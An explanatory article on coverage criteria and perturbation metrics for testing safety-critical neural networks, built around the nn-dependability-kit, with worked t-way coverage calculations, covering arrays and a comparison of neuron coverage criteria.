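# Coverage criteria and perturbation metrics in neural network development

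## The toolkit and the development phases it serves

Coverage criteria and perturbation metrics are measurements that developers apply to a neural network before releasing it in a product whose failure could injure people, such as a driving assistant or a medical image classifier. A coverage criterion measures the share of a list of possibilities that a data set has exercised. The list may contain combinations of weather, light and road surface, or combinations of active units inside the network. A perturbation metric measures how far performance falls when someone blurs the inputs, adds fog or noise to them, or alters them on purpose to cause a mistake. The open-source toolkit nn-dependability-kit, from the Munich research institute fortiss, includes both kinds and assigns each measurement to a phase of development.

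### Networks, data and errors without bugs

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as the label "pedestrian", through a long series of simple calculations. Units called neurons, arranged in layers, do these calculations. In the standard description (see, for example, Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022, *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*), each neuron multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by its weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its activation. One widely used function, ReLU, leaves a positive sum unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero, so engineers can describe a neuron as on or off. The last layer produces a score for each possible answer.

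A training procedure automatically adjusts the network's weights until its answers match the labels on a large set of examples, the training data. Developers hold back other labelled examples as test data, to see how the network does on inputs it wasn't trained on. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Developers usually measure quality by accuracy, the share of test examples that the network classifies correctly. But accuracy can be high even if the test examples leave out rare and awkward cases.

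An engineer can usually trace a wrong output from an ordinary program to a mistake in the code. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018), who introduced the toolkit in *nn-dependability-kit*, stress that a neural network can fail without any programming error or hardware fault. Training fits a function to a finite number of examples, and that function can be badly wrong on other inputs even if it is right on every training example. Their simplest illustration is a team that collects data only in sunny weather for a car that must also drive in snow, a mistake that a code review would not reveal.

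### Why code coverage does not carry over

Software engineers use coverage to measure how thoroughly they have tested a program. Statement coverage is the share of program statements that the tests execute. Branch coverage also requires the tests to take every decision both ways. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) explains a stricter measure, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which requires tests showing that each condition can change a decision's outcome on its own. Suppose a car brakes if there is an obstacle ahead and the car is moving. Three tests suffice for MC/DC: one where both conditions are true, one where only the first is true, and one where only the second is true. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicle electronics, grades safety requirements from A to D by the rigour they demand. According to Aravantinos and Schlicht, in *Making the Relationship between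 Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain*, the standard highly recommends statement coverage at level A and MC/DC at level D.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) points out that full coverage under these measures is intractable for networks that use ReLU and trivial for those that use tanh. A ReLU neuron acts as a branch, because it does one thing with a positive sum and another with a negative one. Ten such neurons allow up to 1,024 combinations of on and off, and a single layer of 256 allows up to 2<sup>256</sup>, a 78-digit number. *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) notes that typical networks may have millions of neurons. Tanh is a smooth function with no branches, so a single test input executes all the code.

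One alternative is to count smaller units inside the network. Neuron coverage, the counterpart of statement coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. Its weakness, as Usman and colleagues point out, is that nearly every test exercises nearly every neuron, while the size of the activations changes from one input to the next.

Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka preferred to count over the inputs. They argued that in ordinary code, a programmer writes a condition such as "if it is raining" because rain needs separate treatment, so a test that takes the branch also covers that situation. Nobody assigns such a meaning to a neuron, and an engineer can at best guess at one afterwards, so a count of neurons has no sure connection to the situations in which the product must work. They therefore proposed partitioning the situations directly. The argument is strong, but Cheng did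 not treat it as final, since the metrics paper of the same year also includes a count over neurons.

### The kit and its four phases

The toolkit grew out of a series of papers. The first, in May 2018, came from fortiss and the car parts supplier DENSO and introduced the coverage measure for driving situations. The metrics paper followed at a conference that October, and the paper on the toolkit itself appeared in November 2018. fortiss' *georg nuehrenberg*, a co-author's publication list, dates the conference version to November 2019. Joint research projects with DENSO and with Audi supported the work, along with a grant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In the work with Audi, a proprietary version of the kit was used to examine a component for highway manoeuvres at level 3, where the car drives itself but the driver must take over on request. The toolkit paper contains no results from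 that use, which is therefore evidence only that a manufacturer tried the method.

The kit divides development into four phases and attaches measurements to each.

| Phase | The developer's doubt | Metric or check | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data preparation | Do the data include the situations in which the network must work? | t-way coverage over operating conditions | A percentage, and a proposal for the next scenario to collect |
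| Training and validation | Is the network right in each scenario, and does it rely on the right part of the image? | Accuracy by scenario; interpretation precision; occlusion sensitivity | Error rates, and shares of image area |
| Testing and generalization | Do correct answers survive haze, noise or attack? Can the network ever break a stated rule? | Perturbation loss; formal verification | Average and maximum fall in confidence; a proof, or a failure to find one |
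| Operation | Does the present input resemble anything in the training data? | Runtime monitor | A warning |

Data preparation begins with a list of operating conditions, such as weather or road surface, each with a finite set of values. A scenario assigns one value to every condition. The paper's small example has five conditions and 72 scenarios, but a realistic list can reach 40 conditions, which gives more than a trillion scenarios even with two values each. Because no dataset could cover that many, the kit measures t-way coverage, the share of value combinations of any t conditions that appear in the data. Someone must first label every image with its conditions, and the coverage figure is only as accurate as those labels.

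Formal verification, used in the testing phase, is the only item in the table that covers all inputs in a stated range rather than a sample. The paper's example is a network that chooses which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. Other modules supply up to ten boxes, each around a detected vehicle. If they have detected only eight, the network must never choose box nine or ten. The developer writes the situation and the forbidden choice as linear constraints, and a solver searches for an input that satisfies both. If none exists, the rule holds for every input in the range.

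Large networks are too complex for such a search, so the instructions in the public GitHub repository *nn-dependability-kit* recommend verifying only the last few layers. If no possible input to those layers leads to a forbidden output, then no photograph can either, because the proof already covers everything the earlier layers can pass on. If the proof fails, the developer can run the training data through the whole network, record the range of each neuron that feeds the last layers (−0.1 to 0.6, for example), and retry the proof within those ranges. This second proof assumes that activations will stay within the recorded ranges on the road, so the system has to check for violations during operation.

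Once the product is in use, nobody supplies the correct answer for each image, so developers can no longer measure accuracy. The kit's runtime monitor instead compares the network's activity with its activity on the training data. After training, the monitor records which neurons of a chosen layer are on or off for each training example and stores these activation patterns in a binary decision diagram, a compact graph for large sets of on-off lists. In operation, it warns when a new pattern is not in the stored set. A warning indicates that the decision has little support from the training data. It is only indirect evidence of an error, because the network can be right on an unfamiliar pattern and wrong on a familiar one.

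### Four attributes and eight metrics

The metrics paper sorts its measures by four attributes of a dependable network. Robustness means that the network withstands distortion and deliberate attack. Interpretability means that engineers understand what it has learned. Completeness concerns the training data, which should cover all important scenarios as far as possible, and correctness is the absence of errors in the task itself. The paper has eight metrics:

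- Scenario coverage gives the share of value pairs, over any two operating conditions, that occur in the data.
- Neuron t-way coverage, which the paper calls k-activation, gives the share of on-off combinations that occur over every group of t neurons in one layer.
- The activation pattern metric takes images from one scenario and gives the share whose number of active neurons is far from that of the largest group.
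- Adversarial confidence loss takes the worst fall in score that any of several alterations causes to each image, and averages it over the test set.
- Scenario-based performance degradation breaks accuracy down by scenario, or discounts it for scenarios that the data lack.
- Interpretation precision gives the share of sensitive image positions, those where a covering patch makes the score collapse, that lie on the object itself.
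- Occlusion sensitivity gives the share of the object's own area that is sensitive in this way.
- Weighted confusion penalises mistakes by their danger, most heavily the mistake of taking a pedestrian for empty background.

A drawing of a pedestrian in the paper shows how interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity differ. The pedestrian occupies 30 positions. Nine positions in the drawing are sensitive, and five of those lie on the body. Interpretation precision is 5/9, which suggests that the network relies partly on the surroundings. Occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, so a patch could hide most of the body without much effect. In a real street photograph, the network relied mostly on the car itself to recognise a red car, but many of the sensitive positions for a person in front of it lay outside the person's body.

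Cheng and colleagues describe these metrics as a complete set in their introduction, but their closing section treats a complete and validated set as a future goal. The closing section is accurate, because the paper defines and illustrates the metrics but reports no experiment in which a better score was associated with fewer failures.

### Two senses of uncertainty

The kit's stated purpose is to provide evidence that uncertainty falls from one phase to the next. Uncertainty here means the developer's lack of grounds for trusting the network. For example, a team that has never tested its network at night is uncertain in this sense about night driving, whatever scores the network produces.

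Machine learning researchers commonly use the word "uncertainty" for an estimate that the network computes about its own answer. In a classifier, the softmax formula turns the raw scores *a* of the last layer into numbers that add up to one. The value for class *c* is exp(*a<sub>c</sub>*) divided by the sum of the exponentials over all classes. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become roughly 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. The simplest uncertainty estimate is one minus the largest value, here about 0.06. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain why such estimates tend to be overconfident. The training labels put the whole probability on a single class, so training pushes the network towards values near one even when the case is unclear. Developers can rescale the scores afterwards, or run the network several times with some connections randomly switched off and average the results. With either method, developers still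 cannot check whether the estimate is realistic, because no data set contains the true uncertainty of an image. Aravantinos and Schlicht consider it most promising to set a threshold and count how many actual faults the estimate catches.

If a network reports 60% confidence on hard images and extensive tests show that it is right on 60% of them, the network's uncertainty is high but the developer's uncertainty about its accuracy on those images is low. The reverse is true if a network reports 99% confidence on images of a kind nobody has tested. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025) combines a network's own estimate with the adequacy of its testing to calculate overall confidence in the component. From here on, "uncertainty" alone means the developer's. The kit's perturbation loss still requires caution, because developers use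 it to reduce their own uncertainty but calculate it from the network's confidence scores.

### Safety cases

Measurements alone do not show that a product is safe enough to release. In many industries, the developer must present a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. According to *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026), the UL 4600 safety standard for autonomous products requires a valid argument to support every claim with evidence and to base that evidence on objective data. The conclusion is still a plain yes or no, and *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) observes that a decision-maker also needs to know how confident to be in that conclusion.

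Goal Structuring Notation is a diagram format for such arguments. The top of the diagram states a goal, for instance that the network functions correctly. A strategy below it splits the goal into smaller ones, assumptions appear at the side, and each branch ends in a piece of evidence. The kit's diagram assumes that software and hardware are free of faults, splits correctness into the four phases, and places the metrics at the ends of the branches. Its creators say the diagram may be incomplete and offer it as a basis for extension. It also covers only the network, while Aravantinos and Schlicht insist that only an entire system, such as a car or a train, is safe or unsafe, and that engineers must derive the requirements on a network from the hazards of the whole system.

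### The kit today and its neighbours

The code is still free to download under the AGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a modified version to publish the source. It contains modules for metrics, test generation, formal verification and runtime monitoring, with worked examples on standard image collections. The documentation describes it as a research tool and doesn't mention maintenance. According to the documentation, the bundled solver may crash on some problems, and industrial users should install IBM's CPLEX instead.

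The nn-dependability-kit seems unlikely to be actively maintained, so a team that adopts it should expect to do its own repairs. Ecosyste.ms' *dependable-ai / nn-dependability-kit*, a record of the repository's activity, showed 25 open issues and no changes for more than a year, when the repository was almost six years old. The record was about a year out of date, so the kit may have been changed since. The institute fortiss lists the kit among the reference tools on its software page, *Open-source-solutions for real applications*, with a disclaimer of liability for research prototypes.

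Newer open tools do some of the same jobs. NNV, a MATLAB program, does formal verification, and its developers had updated it less than three weeks before Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub topics* listed it. DLLib, which SAFEXPLAIN (2025) released in October of that year, compares inputs, activations and outputs with the training data and flags outliers, much as the kit's runtime monitor does. TorchUncertainty deals with the network's own confidence estimates. DNNCov, which Usman and colleagues published in 2022, computes six families of neuron coverage criteria and shows how many tests reach each neuron. fortiss itself now offers OpenSBT, which searches simulations for situations where a driving system fails, and the Evidential Tool Bus, which assembles safety cases from other tools' evidence. The published descriptions of these programs mention neither t-way coverage over operating conditions nor perturbation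 loss.

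## The mathematics of t-way coverage over operating conditions

The t-way coverage of a set of images is the share of value combinations, across every choice of t conditions, that appear in at least one image. Full coverage requires each value to appear at least once when t = 1, and every scenario to appear when t equals the number of conditions. The toolkit's examples use t = 2, where the combinations are pairs, such as night with a wet road.

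### Six photographs of one highway

In the toolkit paper, Cheng and colleagues take six photographs of the same place on the A9 highway near Munich and describe each one by five conditions:

- weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny)
- time (day or night)
- lane (inner or outer)
- curvature (straight, bending left or bending right)
- surface (dry or wet)

Multiplying the number of values for each condition gives 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. The photographs show six of them, or 8.3%.

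There are ten ways to choose two of the five conditions. Weather and curvature together have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values. Each of them also has 6 pairs with each of the three two-valued conditions, which adds 36. Those conditions are time, lane and surface, and any two of them have 4 pairs, which adds 12 and brings the total to 57. Each photograph contains ten pairs, so six photographs contain 60, but many are repeats. The kit finds 32 different pairs, which is 56% of the total.

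The kit's solver then proposes that the next photograph show the inner lane of a dry right-hand bend on a cloudy night. Seven of this scenario's ten pairs are new, and no other scenario would add more. Coverage would rise to 39 of 57, or 68%. The earlier figures of 8.3% and 56% describe the same six photographs, and the second is higher only because the target is lower.

### How the counts grow

If n conditions have v values each, there are v<sup>n</sup> scenarios but only C(n,t) × v<sup>t</sup> combinations of t values, where C(n,t) is the number of ways to choose t conditions out of n. Forty two-valued conditions give about 1.1 trillion scenarios, but only 780 × 4 = 3,120 pairs and 9,880 × 8 = 79,040 triples. In the metrics paper, Cheng and colleagues use the same formula for neuron t-way coverage. Testers can also count combinations of perturbations, such as haze together with blur.

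In the paper that introduced the measure, Cheng and colleagues give an example with 20 conditions of three values each. They correctly count 3,486,784,401 scenarios and 1,710 pairs, but they give 10,260 triples when the correct number is 30,780. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions out of 20, and each choice has 27 combinations of values. The printed number equals 1,140 × 9, as if each choice had only the nine combinations that two conditions have. The paper's general formula is correct, so the error does not affect its results, but a team that used the printed number as its denominator would report three times its true coverage.

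The formula also gives an upper bound on the data needed for full coverage, since a team needs at most one image for each combination. For a fixed t, the number of combinations grows polynomially with the number of conditions n, as n² for pairs and n³ for triples, while the number of scenarios grows exponentially. The main mathematical argument for the measure is that this slower growth makes 100% coverage a target that a project can reach.

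### Exclusions and weights

A developer can exclude combinations that never occur by giving the kit a linear constraint, such as "sunny + night ≤ 1", where each term is 1 if the scenario has that value and 0 otherwise. This constraint removes 12 of the 72 scenarios on the A9 but only one of the 57 pairs. A team might also want to exclude rain on a dry road, which the published count of 57 includes. Without both pairs the total is 55, and the six photographs would score 32/55, or 58%, if none of them shows an excluded pair. Exclusions raise the score without any new data, so a reviewer should ask for the reason behind each one.

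Rules can also together exclude a combination that no single rule excludes. If every tunnel in the region has two lanes and every two-lane road has a crash barrier, then a tunnel without a barrier is impossible. To find the correct denominator, a program must check, for each combination, whether any complete scenario contains it and obeys all the rules. Each check is a satisfiability problem, which can take very long in the worst case, but for fixed t the number of checks is polynomial. Counting all the permitted scenarios is harder still. Cheng and colleagues show that it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. Without exclusions, a program can calculate t-way coverage in polynomial time.

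Another weakness is that a single image is enough to cover a pair. To address this, domain experts give each value a whole-number weight that reflects its importance, and the product of the weights is the number of images that a combination requires. If night and wet road each have weight 3 and all other values have weight 1, the team needs nine images of wet nights, three of dry nights, three of wet days and one of a dry day. Extra images of one combination do not count towards another. Developers can add the weights or take the larger one instead of multiplying.

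Even modest weights lower the score sharply. One example in the paper has three conditions with three values each and six data points, of which three share one scenario, two share another and one stands alone. If every value has weight 2, each pair requires four data points. Coverage of single values is then 15/18, but coverage of pairs is only 18/108, or one sixth. (In another of the paper's weighted examples, the printed result is 1/13, although the sum shown there comes to 5/75, which is 1/15.)

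### How few tests are enough

A covering array is a set of tests that reaches full t-way coverage, and test designers look for the smallest one. Such sets can be surprisingly small because each test contains many combinations; for example, one test of 40 conditions contains 780 pairs.

For pairs of two-valued conditions without exclusions, mathematicians know the exact minimum number of tests. N tests are enough for up to C(N−1, ⌈N/2⌉) conditions, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Six tests are enough for 10 conditions, seven for 15, eight for 35 and nine for 56. In *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints*, Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) explain the result through balance, meaning that each condition is on in about half the tests.

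Six tests can cover all four combinations of settings for any two of ten on/off conditions. This works if each condition is on in exactly three tests and no two conditions have identical or opposite settings throughout. For example, if no test had night without rain, rain would be on in all three night tests and in no others, so the two conditions would have identical settings. If no test had night with rain, their settings would be opposite. By the same reasoning, the settings would be identical if no test had rain without night, and opposite if no test had neither. There are 20 ways to choose the three tests in which a condition is on, and they form ten pairs of opposites. Using one choice from each pair gives ten conditions.

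By this formula, nine tests cover all 3,120 pairs of values of 40 two-valued conditions. A data set could therefore reach 100% pair coverage with nine images, although the conditions allow 1.1 trillion scenarios. This is a reason to use weights or a larger t, and to ask how many images a reported percentage is based on. The toolkit paper describes the number of tests for full pair coverage as quadratic in the number of conditions, which is a correct upper limit but far above the minimum.

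Nine is also the minimum for the A9 example, since weather and curvature alone have nine pairs. The following set covers all 55 pairs that remain after excluding sunny nights and rain on a dry road.

| Weather | Curvature | Time | Lane | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | Straight | Night | Inner | Dry |
| Cloudy | Left | Day | Outer | Dry |
| Cloudy | Right | Day | Outer | Wet |
| Rainy | Straight | Day | Outer | Wet |
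| Rainy | Left | Night | Inner | Wet |
| Rainy | Right | Night | Outer | Wet |
| Sunny | Straight | Day | Outer | Wet |
| Sunny | Left | Day | Outer | Wet |
| Sunny | Right | Day | Inner | Dry |

Exclusions make the smallest set of tests much harder to find. Even for two-valued conditions, the problem becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, so no known method solves every large case quickly. Forbidden pairs also prevent the balance in which every condition is on in exactly half of the tests. For example, if condition 4 may never be on while condition 5 is off, then condition 5 is on in every test where condition 4 is on, and in at least one more.

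Excluding combinations of conditions can raise or lower the minimum number of tests, because each exclusion leaves fewer pairs to cover but also fewer permitted tests to cover them with. Serra and colleagues give an example with five two-valued conditions, which need six tests without any exclusions. The minimum is still six if condition 4 may not be on while condition 5 is off. It drops to five if the same rule also applies to condition 3, and returns to six if it applies to condition 2 as well.

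Serra and colleagues also tried their methods on 300 random problems with 10 to 50 conditions and 1 to 80 forbidden pairs. Their fast heuristic matched every optimum that their exact integer programs found within half an hour, and it solved more than twice as many problems. Adding up to ten forbidden pairs usually raised the minimum number of tests, while adding twenty or more could raise or lower it. Preliminary checks proved 76 of the problems infeasible, including all those with 80 forbidden pairs. ACTS, a test generator from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, still returned a test set for each of these infeasible problems. A team with a long list of exclusions should therefore check it for contradictions before relying on a generated test set.

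These results apply to two-valued conditions, to pairs, and to tests designed from scratch. A team that collects driving data usually has conditions with three or more values, already has thousands of images, and needs to decide what to collect next.

### Choosing the next scenario

The kit answers this with a 0-1 integer program, an optimisation problem in which every variable is either 0 or 1. The program has one variable for each value of each condition, and exactly one value per condition must equal 1, so that the variables describe a single scenario. For every combination that still lacks data there is a further variable, which should be 1 only if the new scenario contains that combination. For night and dry road, the following constraint ensures this:

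0 ≤ night + dry − 2 × covered ≤ 1

If night and dry are both 1, their sum is 2, and the expression stays within its limits only if "covered" is 1. If either is 0, the sum is at most 1, and "covered" must be 0. The solver then maximises the number of covered combinations. Exclusions such as "sunny + night ≤ 1" are additional constraints.

For t = 1 no solver is necessary. A simple procedure goes through the conditions, picks a value that is still missing from each, and repeats until nothing is missing. For t = 3, Cheng and colleagues prove that the best next scenario is hard to find in general. They show that anyone who could always find it quickly could also solve 3-SAT quickly. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses, each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The translation has three steps:

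1. Each variable becomes a condition with the values 0 (false), 1 (true) and 2. The value 2 is a filler with weight zero, so combinations that contain it do not count.
2. Each clause becomes one existing data point. The clause "x or not y or z" is false only if x = 0, y = 1 and z = 0, so the data point has these three values and the filler everywhere else.
3. The question is then whether one new scenario can add a new triple for every choice of three conditions. Such a scenario cannot contain the filler, and it cannot repeat a triple from the existing data. It is therefore an assignment that makes no clause false, which is a solution of the 3-SAT problem.

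The proof is sound but narrower than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction describes the hard problem as finding a smallest set of additional scenarios, but the proof concerns a single next scenario and depends on a value with weight zero. It also shows only that the problem is hard in the worst case. A program could try all 72 scenarios in the A9 example, and commercial solvers can often handle much larger problems.

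A more practical limitation is that the kit picks one scenario at a time. The scenario that adds the most coverage at each step may not belong to the smallest complete set, and Cheng and colleagues leave choosing several at once to future work. They tried the method on a detector for vehicles ahead, using six conditions: weather, road curvature, number of lanes, current lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. These conditions give 96 scenarios and 70 pairs of values, one of which is impossible because a car cannot drive in the second lane of a one-lane road. Starting from five images, the kit proposed six more scenarios to reach full pair coverage, and a driving simulator produced the images for them. The coverage figure counts simulated images and real photographs alike, so a team that fills gaps with simulated images should report the two separately.

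### What full coverage can miss

Let the three digits of a test represent time of day, road surface and road shape, with 1 for night, wet and bend, and 0 for day, dry and straight. The four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 cover every pair, because the combinations 00, 01, 10 and 11 all appear for any two conditions. But they don't include 111, so a network that fails to detect pedestrians only on wet bends at night would pass all four tests with 100% pair coverage.

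Larger sets have the same kind of gap. The nine A9 scenarios in the table above never include a dry outer lane at night or a wet inner lane by day. The six tests that Serra and colleagues list for ten conditions never switch all ten off together. Raising t to 3 covers every triple but can still miss combinations of four.

Coverage has other gaps at any value of t. It counts images whether or not the network classified them correctly. It also leaves out any condition missing from the list, so if nobody thought of low sun, the data can reach 100% coverage without an image of it. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) notes that the method requires developers to divide continuous quantities into a finite set of values. A label such as "rainy" groups drizzle with a cloudburst, so one image of drizzle covers both.

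### Do most failures involve few factors?

Given these gaps, pair or triple coverage is a sensible target only if most failures depend on two or three conditions. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) summarises good evidence that this is true of ordinary software. Kuhn and co-workers analysed fault reports from several software projects and found that 2-way testing could detect over 70% of the faults and 3-way testing about 90%. In a similar study, other researchers found that 6-way testing could detect nearly all the faults.

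The projects differed a good deal, as the following ranges show.

| Interacting factors | Share of faults across projects |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% to 82% |
| 2 | 6% to 47% |
| 3 | 2% to 19% |
| 4 | 1% to 7% |

Even if the premise holds, a coverage figure is useful only if it indicates how many faults a set of tests will find. Qin and colleagues checked this on eight conventional programs, including the text search tool grep, the compression tool gzip and the Linux kernel. They generated more than 270,000 test sets of 2 to 50 tests each, calculated various measures for every set, and compared them with the share of known faults the set detected. They measured the agreement with R², the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit to another.

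They recommend t-way coverage as the best predictor and found that it worked best at t = 3, with an average R² of about 0.59. Their explanation is plausible. With t = 1 or 2, coverage soon reaches 100% and no longer separates good test sets from mediocre ones, while from t = 4 upwards there are so many combinations that every small test set covers only a small fraction of them. Computation time matters too, since the calculation took about 26 times as long for t = 3 as for t = 2, and about 24 times as long for t = 4 as for t = 3.

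R² varied widely around the average. It was about 0.95 in one configuration of grep, but in one configuration of gzip it was 0.04 for randomly generated test sets and 0.01 for sets designed to be more varied. It is also unclear whether plain t-way coverage is better than a weighted average over several values of t, which had a slightly higher average R² of 0.60. The weighted average looks much worse on the paper's second measure of correlation, but the table for that measure repeats the weighted average's R² values, apparently by mistake.

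Two features of the study probably make coverage look better than it would elsewhere. Larger test sets tend to cover more combinations and find more faults, so part of the correlation may reflect test set size. For the three largest programs, the researchers defined each fault by certain combinations of values and counted it as detected when a test contained one of them, which partly builds a link between coverage and detection into the data.

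The few-factors premise is still an assumption for learned models, because none of the eight programs is a learned model and the literature that brings t-way coverage to machine learning also takes the premise from software. *Active Learning with Combinatorial Coverage* (2023) describes the transfer as treating a model's input features as the parameters of a system. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics to Anticipate Classification Error* (2023) cites the finding that most software faults come from interactions among two, three or four components. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* also presents the few-factors result as an empirical finding about software.

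The finding that most software faults involve only a few variables may not carry over unchanged to neural networks. A software fault often depends on a condition that a programmer wrote in the code, and such conditions usually involve only a few variables. A network has no such coded conditions for weather or road surface. Its output depends on all the pixels together, and a failure can result from many small effects, such as slight blur, low contrast, an unusual coat and a cluttered background, none of which would matter much alone. Some failures, however, plausibly result mostly from just two operating conditions. Darkness and rain both reduce contrast, and a network trained mostly on dry days could fail on wet nights whatever the curvature of the road.

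Networks also tend to fail on only some of the inputs that share a combination of conditions. In ordinary software, a pair of settings that triggers a fault typically does so every time, so one test is enough to find it. A network might misclassify 5% of the images from wet nights. One image would then have only a 5% chance of revealing the problem, and a team would need 59 independent images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. Nine images, the number required if night and wet road each have weight 3, would give a chance of about 37%.

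Researchers could test the premise directly using a record of the network's errors on a large set of images with detailed labels. For each group of errors, they would look for the smallest combination of conditions that clearly raises the error rate, then compare the results with the 70% and 90% figures from software. Studies of set difference coverage, the share of combinations in one data set that are missing from another, can show whether gaps in the training data are associated with errors, but not how many conditions a typical failure involves.

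## Counting neuron activations as coverage

Unlike t-way coverage over operating conditions, counting neuron activations requires no labels or list of conditions. A program runs the test images through the network, records which neurons are on for each image, and reports the share of possibilities that occurred.

### Neuron coverage and neuron t-way coverage

Neuron coverage is the share of neurons that at least one test input activates. It depends heavily on the threshold above which a neuron counts as active, which is often zero. Usman and colleagues measured it for ResNet20, a network that sorts small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. The 10,000 standard test images covered 100% of the neurons at a threshold of zero, 99% at 0.5 and 14% at 0.75.

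Neuron t-way coverage instead counts on-off combinations of t neurons. Each neuron has two values, so the formula for operating conditions gives a denominator of C(c,t) × 2<sup>t</sup> for a layer of c neurons. With t = 1, a layer of 2,048 neurons has 4,096 cells, because each neuron must be on for at least one input and off for at least one other. With t = 2, the layer has 2,096,128 pairs and therefore 8,384,512 cells. With t = 3, it has about 11.4 billion cells.

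A single image fills one of the four cells for every pair, so pair coverage starts at 25%, and a figure of 40% is less impressive than it looks. By the formula for covering arrays, 15 inputs could fill all 8,384,512 cells if testers were free to choose the activation patterns, but they can only choose images and the network determines the resulting patterns.

*Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a testing tool called DeepCT and defined two versions of the measure. Sparse coverage is the share of neuron groups for which every on-off combination has appeared. Dense coverage, which is the same as neuron t-way coverage, is the share of all on-off combinations, across all groups, that have appeared.

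| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | off | off | off | off |
| B | off | on | off | on |
| C | on | off | on | off |
| D | on | on | on | on |

Neurons 1 and 3 always have the same state, and so do neurons 2 and 4. These two pairs each show only two of the four possible combinations, while the other four pairs show all four. Sparse coverage is therefore 4 of 6 pairs, or 67%, and dense coverage is 20 of 24 combinations, or 83%. Ma and colleagues also define (p,t)-completeness, the share of groups whose own coverage is at least p. Here (0.5, 2)-completeness is 100%, because every pair shows at least half of its combinations, and (1, 2)-completeness is 67%, the same as sparse coverage.

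### The other criteria

Researchers have proposed many variants, several of which compare each activation with the neuron's range of values on the training data. Usman and colleagues used the standard test images to measure the scores in the table for ResNet20 and for LeNet-1, a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

| Criterion | What has to occur | LeNet-1 | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
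| Neuron coverage, threshold 0 | The neuron is on for some input | 100% | 100% |
| Multisection coverage, 10 sections | An activation falls in each of 10 equal sections of the neuron's training range | 95% | 99% |
| Multisection coverage, 1,000 sections | The same, with 1,000 sections | 60% | 71% |
| Boundary coverage | An activation lies above the training range, and another lies below it | 0.9% | 5.6% |
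| Strong activation coverage | An activation lies above the training range | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Top-k coverage, k = 10 | The neuron is among the 10 most active in its layer for some input | 89% | 65% |
| Sign-sign coverage | A neuron changes sign, the others in its layer do not, and a neuron in the next layer changes sign | 6% | 25% |

The same images score anywhere from under 1% to 100% depending on the criterion and its settings, so a coverage figure is meaningless unless both are reported with it. Low boundary coverage indicates that the test images resemble the training images, which is not necessarily a defect. A team could raise it by adding images that no camera would produce.

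Sign-sign coverage is one of four criteria modelled on MC/DC. The other three replace one or both sign changes with a change in value. All four compare pairs of inputs, so the computation grows with the square of the number of tests. Usman and colleagues made this manageable by treating groups of neurons as single units.

Cheng and colleagues' activation pattern metric measures consistency within one scenario rather than coverage. For example, with 100 neurons, the number of active neurons can be divided into ten equal ranges. If most images have 40 to 50 active neurons, the metric counts the images with fewer than 30 or more than 60.

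Surprise coverage measures how far the activations for a test input lie from those for the training data. These distances have no upper limit, so the tester sets one, divides the range below it into buckets, and reports the share of buckets that contain at least one test input. The calculation can be slow. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) needed more than 12 hours to compute one version of surprise coverage for a single test set of ImageNet photographs, because the program compared every test input with a million training images.

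### What a neuron count can and cannot tell a developer

Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers and found three uses for coverage. Researchers use it to judge whether a test set is adequate, to guide test generation, and to choose which inputs are worth labelling. They assume that a test set that exercises more of a network's behaviour is more likely to reveal errors.

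Cheng and colleagues justify looking at combinations in the layers near the output by arguing that an active ReLU neuron there indicates that the network has detected a high-level feature. A combination of active neurons would then represent a scenario that nobody had to label. If low sun produces an unusual combination, the count can include it even though nobody listed low sun as an operating condition.

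But because neurons have no assigned meaning, a gap in the count is hard to act on. A team that learns neurons 17 and 803 are never on together still doesn't know which photographs to take, as it would if it learned that it had no images of wet roads at night. Yuan and colleagues add that neurons, unlike program statements, are not separate units. The neurons in a layer process each feature jointly, and a neuron below the threshold can still influence the answer, whereas a statement that doesn't run has no effect.

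Some combinations may also be impossible. Suppose neuron A is on when a value x is above 1, and neuron B is on when the same x is above 0. Then A can never be on while B is off, and no test set can cover more than three of the pair's four combinations. In the DeepCT example, neurons 1 and 3 may always agree because the four inputs are too similar or because the weights make any other result impossible, and the coverage figure is the same in both cases. An engineer can exclude sunny nights by common sense, but finding the impossible neuron combinations requires a solver. Ma and colleagues used one to generate digit images for missing combinations, and some of those images fooled the network. An input that a solver finds may still never occur on the road.

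I therefore think neuron t-way coverage is more useful for finding odd inputs than as a target.

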